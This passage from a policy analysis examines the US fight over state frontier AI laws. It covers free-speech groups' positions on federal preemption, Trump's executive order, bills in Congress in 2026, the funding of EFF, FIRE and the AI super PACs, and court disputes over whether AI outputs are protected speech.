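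The ACLU's position is harder to establish because searches found no separate ACLU statement on the moratorium or the defence bill. Its work on discrimination and privacy would give it reasons to defend state laws, and it may well have joined one of the coalitions, but neither point proves that it took a position.

FIRE does not seem to have taken a position on preemption either. Two searches found no statement for or against it, though they don't rule one out. FIRE began 2025 by preparing for AI bills "at both the state and federal levels", and it objected to the bills' effects on speech, whichever government passed them. John Coleman's 2026 remark that consistency isn't the same as constitutionality fits this approach and leaves open whether Congress should override the states.

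### What a group's position on preemption can prove

Speech groups' positions on preemption help to separate the three explanations. For a group that believes most state AI bills threaten expression, a ten-year moratorium would be an easy way to block many of them at once, including bills it had never heard of. A group that mainly served the companies that wanted preemption, or used free speech as a pretext for less regulation, would probably support the moratorium, but one that objected to particular laws on principle might oppose it because it would also block good laws.

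EFF refused in May 2025, well before the Senate vote made refusal look safe, and said openly that companies were the main beneficiaries. This is fairly strong evidence that EFF did not criticise SB 1047 on the industry's behalf. Mozilla's signature is similar and perhaps better evidence, since Mozilla had ended up closer than EFF to opposing SB 1047 outright.

There are reasons not to read too much into EFF's refusal to support the moratorium. EFF liked some of the laws that the moratorium would have blocked, so it gave up less than it might seem. It had also long opposed federal preemption of stronger state privacy laws, so its refusal shows a consistent view about state authority, but not necessarily about speech. The industry was also divided, so a group could oppose the moratorium and still agree with a large AI company. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different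 Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

The moratorium would also have protected free speech less than it seemed to. Its exceptions would have let a state punish misleading election videos under a law covering every kind of editing, with or without AI, and that law might restrict more speech than an AI-specific one. A free-speech group that read the exceptions carefully could have decided that the moratorium did little for speech.

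Support for preemption is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Someone who thinks most state AI laws violate the First Amendment could sincerely prefer a single federal law, which one lawsuit could test, because challenging state laws one at a time is slow and expensive. Andy Jung of TechFreedom made a related point in a 2026 article for the Washington Legal Foundation, noting that litigation "can only tackle one law at a time". Jung wanted preemption to come from Congress.

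R Street is probably the best example of a sincere supporter of the moratorium. In June 2026 it joined FIRE, EFF and the ACLU in opposing the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would override future state laws on digital replicas and that OpenAI and YouTube supported. If R Street simply wanted whatever national rule the large companies wanted, it should have supported that bill too. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, also supported the moratorium. Bullock explains that Polis wanted to get rid of the Colorado law he had signed, a motive unrelated to industry money.

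FIRE's position on federal preemption would have been the most informative of any group's, because it had criticised so many state AI bills, but it apparently never took one. It passed up a chance to endorse a policy that much of the industry wanted, though it may have stayed silent because its staff were busy or because it thought preemption was outside its mission.

### Free speech in the executive order

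The order moved First Amendment arguments from lobbying letters into federal policy. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include two kinds of law (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)):

- laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs"
- laws whose disclosure or reporting duties may breach the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution

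The second category rests on essentially the same argument NetChoice had made against the RAISE Act six months earlier. It could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but only if Commerce officials decided that the disclosures were unconstitutional. Courts have not ruled on that question for either law. Public risk assessments would be easier to attack on that ground than incident reports.

The phrase "truthful outputs" has less to do with established free-speech law. The First Amendment protects much speech that is mistaken, fictional or a matter of opinion, partly so that officials do not have to decide what is true. A rule against altering *truthful* outputs requires someone to decide which outputs are true. The order's example was the Colorado law, which it said "may even force AI models to produce false results". Bullock, who thinks the law is bad, found nothing in it that required untruthful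 outputs. The law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful.

The order's argument somewhat resembles FIRE's argument about the Texas bill, since both concern developers changing a model's answers to avoid charges of discrimination. But FIRE worried about the loss of lawful speech in general, including offensive speech, while the order's test is whether an answer is true. The order also uses the idea differently, directing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when consumer-protection law overrides state laws that require such changes, on the theory that an altered answer deceives the customer. A free-speech group might worry about that theory because it would give a federal agency a say in which answers are deceptive.

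The order is also inconsistent about compelled speech. It treats state disclosure requirements as a possible constitutional violation, but directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The First Amendment limits both federal and state governments, so if forcing a developer to describe its safety practices is unconstitutional, a national rule that did so would be unconstitutional too.

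NetChoice said it was "particularly encouraged by the Order's focus on protecting the First Amendment", and in the same statement it welcomed the prospect of FCC transparency rules that would protect "both consumers and innovation". In June it had told Governor Hochul that New York's transparency rules compelled speech. The two positions can be reconciled if NetChoice expected the federal rules to require companies to disclose only plain facts, but it did not say so. This is some of the better evidence in the dispute that free-speech arguments were borrowed for tactical reasons, because NetChoice's objection seems to have depended on whether the rules were state or federal.

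Even so, the order relied mainly on other legal arguments. Its section on lawsuits names interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations, while free speech falls under a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful". Bullock presumes that the reference to commerce comes from a16z's argument. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, a16z also gave commerce priority over free speech.

The leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It also blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed version omits all of this. Bullock thought the change reduced the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

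### What Commerce and the Justice Department did next

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on time, on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for a list that S&P Global Market Intelligence expected to guide the task force's lawsuits. The FTC was also late with its policy statement. By late April, the missed deadlines were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could act against the states, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

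Jung reported on 22 June that Commerce had still published neither the list nor the notice that was supposed to deny some broadband money to states on the list. Searches in December found no sign of either. The delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline for considering a disclosure standard depends on when the list is published. So a year after the order, the government had apparently not said which state laws it thought unconstitutionally compelled speech.

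The threat to funding could still have influenced states while they waited. Bullock considered it the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. More than $21 billion of broadband money was potentially at stake, and a state that won in court might wait years to be paid. But the threat was weakest in the states with the strongest frontier AI bills. Two conservative commentators whom Bullock quotes had pointed out during the moratorium fight that wealthy states such as California and New York "can afford to take a pass". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

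The task force had more success in court, though it depended on a private company, Elon Musk's xAI. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, and a judge soon blocked enforcement. In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Neither law is about frontier safety. Jung expected the department to have a harder time winning cases it started alone.

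The administration seems to have been mainly interested in what it regards as ideological bias. In July it issued a proposal against state AI laws that again singled out Colorado's Act, even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In November the Justice Department created another task force, which will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is unclear how this task force will work with the group that challenges state laws.

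### Bills in Congress in 2026

The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a "national policy framework" that asked for a law to preempt burdensome state rules. Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had promised not to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Members of both parties produced drafts over the next six months:

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules |
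|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn, March) | Overrides those that conflict with it | A national framework |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Young and Cantwell) | None stated; Jung thinks it could lead to implied preemption | Voluntary best practices from a federal AI centre |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June) | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years | A national framework |
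| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

Blackburn's draft reverses her position less than it appears to, because when she abandoned the moratorium in 2025, she said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own. Jung's reading of the Young and Cantwell bill seems optimistic for supporters of preemption, since voluntary advice from a federal agency would not normally displace a state's mandatory rules.

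The bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, shows how far preemption had moved from the free-speech argument. It would have overridden state laws on developing models, which include most frontier safety laws. It would have left alone state laws on deploying, distributing or using AI, which include most of the deepfake, chatbot and labelling laws that FIRE spends most of its time opposing. The compromise would therefore have helped frontier developers a good deal but done very little for groups worried about what people may say with AI.

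Several groups criticised the compromise. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the compromise did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A House commission on AI co-chaired by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and to resolve doubts in favour of the states.

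The September draft would be the most awkward for companies that had asked for one national rule, because it would preempt state laws but might replace them with a stricter federal one. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block a model's release, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those provisions are close to the parts of SB 1047 that the industry fought hardest, and the power to block a release raises the prior-restraint problem much more directly than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does.

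By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only one Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs. Congress had not enacted a preemption law by early December 2026, so the state frontier AI laws remained in place. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Many of them have defended state AI laws, so a bill that overrides those laws without replacing them with substantial federal duties is now unlikely to pass.

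## Who funds the groups that opposed the bills

Financial records can test the shared-funding explanation more directly than the other two. How much they reveal depends on the kind of organisation:

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it must make public |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | EFF, FIRE | Yearly income and spending, but usually not donors' names |
| Trade association | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress | Yearly income and spending, but not a list of members |
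| Campaigning nonprofit | Build American AI, Public First Action | Yearly income and spending, but usually not donors' names |
| Super PAC | Leading the Future, American Mission | Donors' names and amounts, and payments to suppliers |

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs grew out of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects companies' independent spending on elections.

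### Trade associations and think tanks

Technology companies pay dues to trade associations such as NetChoice and Chamber of Progress to speak for them. Almost by definition, then, shared funding explains why these groups take positions the companies like. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, calls Chamber of Progress a "left-of-center technology trade group" and notes that its founder, Adam Kovacevich, is a former Google public policy executive. But a member may disagree with a particular letter, so an association's position is not evidence of what each company in it thinks.

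The AI Alliance is harder to classify because universities take part alongside companies, and a university may care more about access to open models for research than about any company's profits. The American Innovators Network ran a campaign page asking New Yorkers to oppose the RAISE Act. The page lists no members or funders, so a visitor could not tell whether the small start-ups the group defends had paid for it. The group may name its members and funders elsewhere.

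A company's donation to a think tank such as TechFreedom or R Street would raise a question about the think tank's independence, and answering it would require the dates and sizes of the gifts. Their signatures on coalition letters alongside trade associations are not enough to answer it, since think tanks sceptical of regulation would probably have signed anyway. R Street's opposition to the NO FAKES Act suggests some independence but is not evidence of who its donors are. Whether shared funding explains either group's positions remains untested.

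### EFF's income

EFF publishes a detailed breakdown of its income. It wrote its SB 1047 letter in March 2024, during the financial year that EFF's *Annual Report 2024* covers. EFF's *Statement of Activities* (2015) gives similar figures for ten years earlier:

| Source of income | 2013–14 | Share | 2023–24 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | $4.8 million | 33% | $20.3 million | 61% |
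| Court-settlement awards | $1.3 million | 9% | $6.1 million | 18% |
| Investments | $1.0 million | 7% | $4.9 million | 15% |
| Companies | $4.4 million | 30% | $0.9 million | 3% |
| Foundation grants | $2.6 million | 18% | $0.8 million | 2% |
| Other | $0.5 million | 4% | $0.2 million | 1% |
| Total | $14.6 million | | $33.2 million | |

Companies supplied about 3% of EFF's income in the year of the letter. Most of that, $658,300, came through programs in which employees or customers chose the charity, such as employer matching of staff donations. Large technology companies often run such programs, so some of the money may have come from AI developers, but EFF does not name the companies. Other company gifts came to $235,800, or 0.7% of income.

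EFF thanks four companies by name: the search engine DuckDuckGo, the security company Corellium, the publisher No Starch Press and Fastly, which speeds up website delivery. None of them develops frontier models. EFF thanks the same four in its *2025 Annual Report*.

The year was unusually good for EFF because it received $11.7 million in legacy gifts, which are typically left in wills. Excluding those gifts raises companies' share to only 4%. 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* shows revenue falling by 26% to $21.6 million in what appears to be the following year, when EFF spent $25.8 million. If so, EFF was running a deficit when it came out in May 2025 against the federal moratorium, which many technology companies wanted. This suggests that EFF was not choosing its position to attract corporate money.

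EFF receives some of its income as court awards from class-action settlements. When some of the settlement money cannot practically reach the victims, a judge may approve giving it to a charity whose work is related to the case. Nearly all of EFF's awards that year, $5.7 million, came from a case against the bank Wells Fargo. The parties usually propose the recipient, so these awards are not quite free of outside influence, but no AI company was a defendant in any of the four cases EFF lists. Legacy gifts, court awards and investments together made up just over two thirds of EFF's income, and an AI company could not have threatened to withdraw any of that money over a bill.

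Foundations may contribute more than their 2% share suggests, because EFF seems to count only grants newly awarded that year, not instalments of earlier ones. The foundations it thanks include Ford, Open Society, Alfred P. Sloan and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists a $2 million grant from the Filecoin Foundation for EFF's general operations. Filecoin is a cryptocurrency network that pays people to store files, so this donor has an interest in technology policy, but no obvious interest in the duties of frontier AI developers.

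Ten years earlier, companies had supplied 30% of EFF's income. Most of that came from Humble Bundle, an online video game shop that lets customers direct part of the price to charity, so customers had more say over it than executives did. EFF kept arguing that code is speech as the share of company money fell. This is only weak evidence against the idea that EFF's principles depended on company money, because game buyers had no stake in AI law.

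### FIRE's income

FIRE publishes much less about where its money comes from. According to FIRE's *Financial Statements* (2025), contributions and grants made up $36.5 million of its $39.9 million income in the year to June 2025, or 91%. The accounts list individuals, companies, foundations and other nonprofits as sources, but don't give the amount from each group or name any donor. This is lawful and common among charities, but it means the accounts don't show whether AI companies fund FIRE.

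FIRE's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025) thanks more than 10,000 donors. That number shows wide support, but not how much of the money comes from a few large donors. If 10,000 people each gave $100, they would supply only $1 million, and larger donors would have to supply the other $35 million.

FIRE's audited accounts show that at the end of June 2025 it held less than $60,000 in restricted gifts, meaning gifts that donors reserved for a particular purpose. The money was for summer internships and a project on professors' political donations. AI is not among the purposes listed for that money or for the restricted funds that FIRE spent during the year. But FIRE's accounting rules exclude from both lists any restricted gift that it received and spent within the same year, and a company could also support FIRE's AI work with an unrestricted gift.

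The timing of FIRE's growth suggests that AI money did not drive it. Ballotpedia's *Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression* shows revenue rising from $16 million in 2021 to $37.1 million in 2022, by far its largest jump. FIRE's financial year ends in June, so the jump came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It coincided with FIRE's expansion beyond campuses, when the group changed its name and mission. Revenue then stayed between $33 million and $40 million. Contributions rose by 13% in the year to June 2025, after FIRE had begun to campaign on AI bills, but any of its many other disputes over speech might have attracted the extra money.

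FIRE also spends little on federal lobbying. FIRE (2025) reported $30,000 in lobbying expenses in a disclosure posted that April, which probably covered one quarter. Its total expenses for the year were $29.6 million. The $30,000 includes federal lobbying on every subject but excludes testimony in state legislatures, where FIRE did much of its work on AI bills.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

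AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), more than EFF and FIRE together received in a year for all their work. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and executives gave more than $180 million to super PACs and campaigning nonprofits. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it is wrong to treat all of it as spending against regulation.

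Three sets of committees matter most:

| Network | Largest disclosed donors | Where it spent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Mostly Congress |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's nonprofit in February 2026 | Mostly Congress |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State legislatures, including Texas |

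The Leading the Future network began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates from both parties, at the state and national level, and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. Its main aim is a single federal rule that overrides state laws. It has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, a design it copied from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

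Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, shows that the lead committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz gave two thirds, and the Brockmans gave the rest except for a few hundred thousand dollars, which included $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. The committee is more a16z's political operation than the whole industry's, and it is consistent with what the firm had been arguing since its 2024 campaign against SB 1047.

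The network claims to have raised much more than its federal filings show. In January, it claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it and its affiliates had taken in more than $140 million.

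Part of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. The announced totals may also have included donations that were promised but not yet made. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to make another donation of that size, calling the subject "so much of a distraction".

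Some of the groups' spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. In May, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were using shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). This is an allegation, and even if it is correct, the hidden recipients are most likely advertising firms and consultants, which campaigns usually pay for.

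Meta worked mainly through its own committees and in the states, where legislators were writing the frontier AI bills. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists three of these committees: the American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, counts $45 million in the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million in a committee for California, but found that all of Meta's committees together had spent only $1.9 million by late June.

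A committee's unspent money can still worry legislators who expect to face it at the next election. The tracker lists Making Our Tomorrow as Meta's committee for Illinois, but the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 anyway.

The spending produced few clear victories in Congress. In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won by the time CNBC counted. Political committees often back incumbents and favourites who would have won without them, so that record overstates the spending's effect. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the network spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concluded that most of the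 crypto and AI money in races where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York Assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, as its first named target. Bores was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. The network publicly opposed him before Governor Hochul signed the Act. According to Transformer's records, Leading the Future sent $5 million to Think Big, its Democratic arm, on 15 December 2025, four days before she signed.

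Supporters of the Act used this against the industry. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, celebrated the signing as a victory over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs". Hochul narrowed the Act before signing it, so the opposition did not lose completely. But trade associations and companies had lobbied her for months, and the threat to Bores's congressional campaign gave her no obvious reason to change a state law.

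Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assemblymember, even though Bores's supporters outspent his opponents in every count that compares the two camps. That makes his loss hard to read as a warning to legislators who write frontier AI bills. Rogelberg counts $19 million from pro-safety groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Other counts differ. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone, and Sledge found $21.3 million for the two networks combined.

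Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. On election night he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them. He had been expected to win, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, thought it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," Calvin said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin had an interest in saying so, but these facts support his claim reasonably well.

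Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress said the purpose of such spending was "sending a signal to other politicians". On that view, Leading the Future could succeed without beating Bores if it showed that writing an AI bill without the industry's help has political consequences. But Public First muddled the signal by showing that a legislator who wrote such a bill could also attract a very large sum in support. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

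### The money behind the safety groups

Opponents of SB 1047 criticized the safety side's funding in 2024. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an article in the newsletter From the New World, accused "unscientific Doomer billionaires" of paying the salaries of staff at the Center for AI Safety, which it called a co-sponsor of the bill. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI might cause human extinction. The sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the charity's separate lobbying arm. The article names no donors and gives no amounts or dates.

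The accusation could well be partly true, since rich people who fear extinction have an obvious reason to fund a group that tries to prevent it. But the article does not show that the Action Fund or Encode changed its position after a gift, so money's influence on them is untested, as it is for TechFreedom and R Street.

A donor who supports a bill like SB 1047 only out of fear of extinction gains nothing financially from it, whereas a16z invests in companies the bill might have affected. The accusation of self-interest is therefore weaker against donors motivated only by that fear, but the accusation that a few rich people have too much influence over policy is not. Anthropic is still open to the accusation of self-interest, because it sells AI models and has become the safety side's best-known political donor.

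Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that set up super PACs to oppose Leading the Future. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI regulation. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. The criticism has some merit, particularly for SB 53, because Anthropic had already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

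However, Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047 and then backed SB 53 before it made the donation. Its gifts may show how much it wanted regulation, but they cannot explain why Encode and the Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 two years earlier. Contrary to the usual account, Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. He heads a trade association that opposed those laws, so he is hardly neutral, but the order of events is consistent with his claim.

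The safety network is no more open about its donors than its rival. By February, Public First Action had reportedly raised nearly $50 million, and Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. About $30 million came from undisclosed donors, although the group campaigns for transparency. According to Sledge, Anthropic has stipulated that the nonprofit cannot spend the company's money on elections. This condition has limited effect because Anthropic's money can cover other expenses, which frees the nonprofit's other funds for elections.

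*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, mentions in passing that OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin. A subpoena is a demand for information or testimony, so it shows what OpenAI wanted to know and is not evidence about who funds Encode.

### Did positions follow the money?

The shared-funding explanation fits trade associations and a16z well, but this is unsurprising because companies and investors are expected to pay for campaigns in their own interest. It has much less support for the civil-liberties groups, where it would matter more.

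None of the AI super PACs existed when the legislature debated SB 1047, so their money cannot explain what EFF, Mozilla or the other nonprofits wrote in 2024. An older donor might have influenced them, but the published accounts list no AI developer as a substantial donor to EFF, and FIRE's accounts list no donors. Both groups also held the relevant principles before those principles were useful to AI companies.

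EFF has often taken positions that AI companies would dislike, including on CalCompute's funding and on preemption. In February 2025, it sued Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, over the privacy of government records. The lawsuit shows that EFF was willing to offend one of its richest potential donors, but not that it would defy its funders, since Musk is not a known donor.

EFF has also sided with the industry in court. It filed a brief supporting NetChoice, a trade association, in the 2024 Supreme Court cases over social-media companies' right to decide what to publish, and it counted the result as a victory. Companies supplied 3% of EFF's income in the same period, so its agreement with NetChoice about free speech did not require much corporate money.

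FIRE's donors are private, so it is harder to tell whether tech money influences its views on AI. But FIRE opposed the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI and YouTube supported. If OpenAI or YouTube's owner, Google, funds FIRE, then FIRE acted against a donor's wishes. If neither does, their money cannot explain FIRE's views on AI. FIRE could still have received a secret gift from a company or investor that stayed out of the dispute over the act.

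EFF also appears to have a link to a sponsor of SB 1047. It runs a network of independent local groups called the Electronic Frontier Alliance, and one of the nine groups that joined in 2024 was Encode Justice Georgia, apparently a chapter of the organisation that was sponsoring the bill that year. This link doesn't show that EFF secretly supported the bill, and a shared donor or a copy of EFF's letter on an opponent's website calls for the same caution.

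Private foundations have to list their grants in their tax filings, so a researcher could use those filings to reconstruct part of FIRE's donor list. Campaigning nonprofits must also report their grants to other organisations, although they file many months later. If Build American AI or Public First Action gave money to a civil-liberties group or think tank during the 2026 campaign, the donor's filing for that year should show the payment. A direct gift from a company or a living individual would be much harder to trace, because neither has to publish a list of donations to charities.

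## Free-speech claims in court and against federal controls in 2026

A lawyer who argues in court that an AI law is a prior restraint has to say whose speech it restrains, which a lobbyist making the same argument against a bill can leave out. An AI model has no constitutional rights, so the rights must belong to the developer, who writes the code and trains the model, or to the user, who asks questions and reads the answers. By 2026 courts had only partly resolved either claim. That year the federal government also began to restrict AI companies, and groups that had objected to state bills had to decide whether the same objections applied to federal restrictions.

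### Whether a model's output is speech

In March 2026, TechFreedom, the think tank that had signed joint letters against both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, published a detailed case for protecting AI outputs under the First Amendment. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases.

One argument rests on the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of *Peking Review*, won because the law burdened his own rights as a reader. Barthold concludes that a text's origin does not matter, so an American has as much right to read a chatbot's answer as a foreign magazine.

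The other line protects editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said social-media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. Barthold thinks a developer does something similar when it selects training data, sets goals for a model's behaviour and limits what the model will answer.

The argument about readers seems stronger than the one about developers, because an editor reads an article before printing it, but a developer never sees most of its model's answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has suggested that human choice of this kind may matter, an idea Barthold calls wrong in law and unworkable in practice. But in all eight reader cases that Barthold summarises, the government was trying to keep someone from material that other people had created, so a court could still decide that text no human wrote is different.

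Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a chatbot's answer is not its developer's message, because developers build chatbots that can produce almost any statement, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. He says the answer is not the user's message either, just as a librarian's reply is not the message of the person who asked the question. Salib would still give outputs some protection. He would treat rules about them like rules about listening, or about tools such as loudspeakers, which courts judge more leniently.

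The disagreement would matter for a law forbidding models to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. On Barthold's view, the law would be a content-based restriction on speech and would face strict scrutiny, while on Salib's it would be closer to a rule about a tool. A state might win under either test, since preventing a pandemic is about as strong an interest as a government can have, but it would have to draft the law much more narrowly to survive strict scrutiny.

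In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it protects text people use a model to create. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both want governments to be able to stop the release of dangerous models, and their conclusion about weights supports that goal.

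It also rests partly on a misreading of *Bernstein*, the encryption case. They write that the Ninth Circuit decided that object code is not expressive, but the majority left that question open, so the case does not settle the status of weights.

Even if a court did treat a model as speech, they think a requirement for government approval before release could survive as an administrative licensing scheme, provided it had procedural safeguards. A rule requiring AI research to be kept secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They may be too optimistic about approval schemes, because the permits courts have accepted, such as those for parades, usually leave officials little discretion. An official deciding whether a frontier model is safe would have a great deal.

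One of the first judges to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, took his own life. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

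FIRE filed a brief urging immediate review by a higher court. The brief shows that FIRE was willing to defend protection for outputs even in a case where the facts would make most people side with the mother. The case later settled. An early ruling by one trial judge binds no other court, so *Garcia* is weak authority for the view that outputs are unprotected.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 AI Act. The Act's anti-discrimination duties applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or insurance. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI said the Act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened its users' speech. The company also made claims about interstate commerce, due process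 and equal protection.

xAI's boldest argument was that developing a model is itself an "expressive act". According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI said that to comply, it would have to change its training data and its system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to match Colorado's views on fairness and race. xAI argued that the state would then be rewriting the company's expression, and that a court should apply strict scrutiny.

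This argument is reasonable for a general chatbot, because retraining a model for one purpose can change its answers on other subjects. It is much weaker for the decisions the Act addressed. A lender who rejects an applicant on a model's advice has taken an action, and discrimination law applied to such decisions long before AI.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first court action against a state AI law and reported that the department and xAI both objected on free-speech grounds to "state-enforced orthodoxy". But Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the department's complaint as alleging a violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. xAI seems to have made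 most of the formal speech claims, though the department may have raised speech elsewhere.

The court soon suspended enforcement, though this was not a victory for the speech argument. HR Dive reports that the judge granted a joint motion and that xAI was to file new papers within 28 days of Colorado adopting a new law or rules. Colorado then replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires developers to supply documentation and businesses to notify the people affected. It also divides liability when someone sues under existing discrimination law. xAI's original complaint therefore attacks duties that the state has replaced, and a speech challenge to the new ones would probably have to focus on compelled disclosure.

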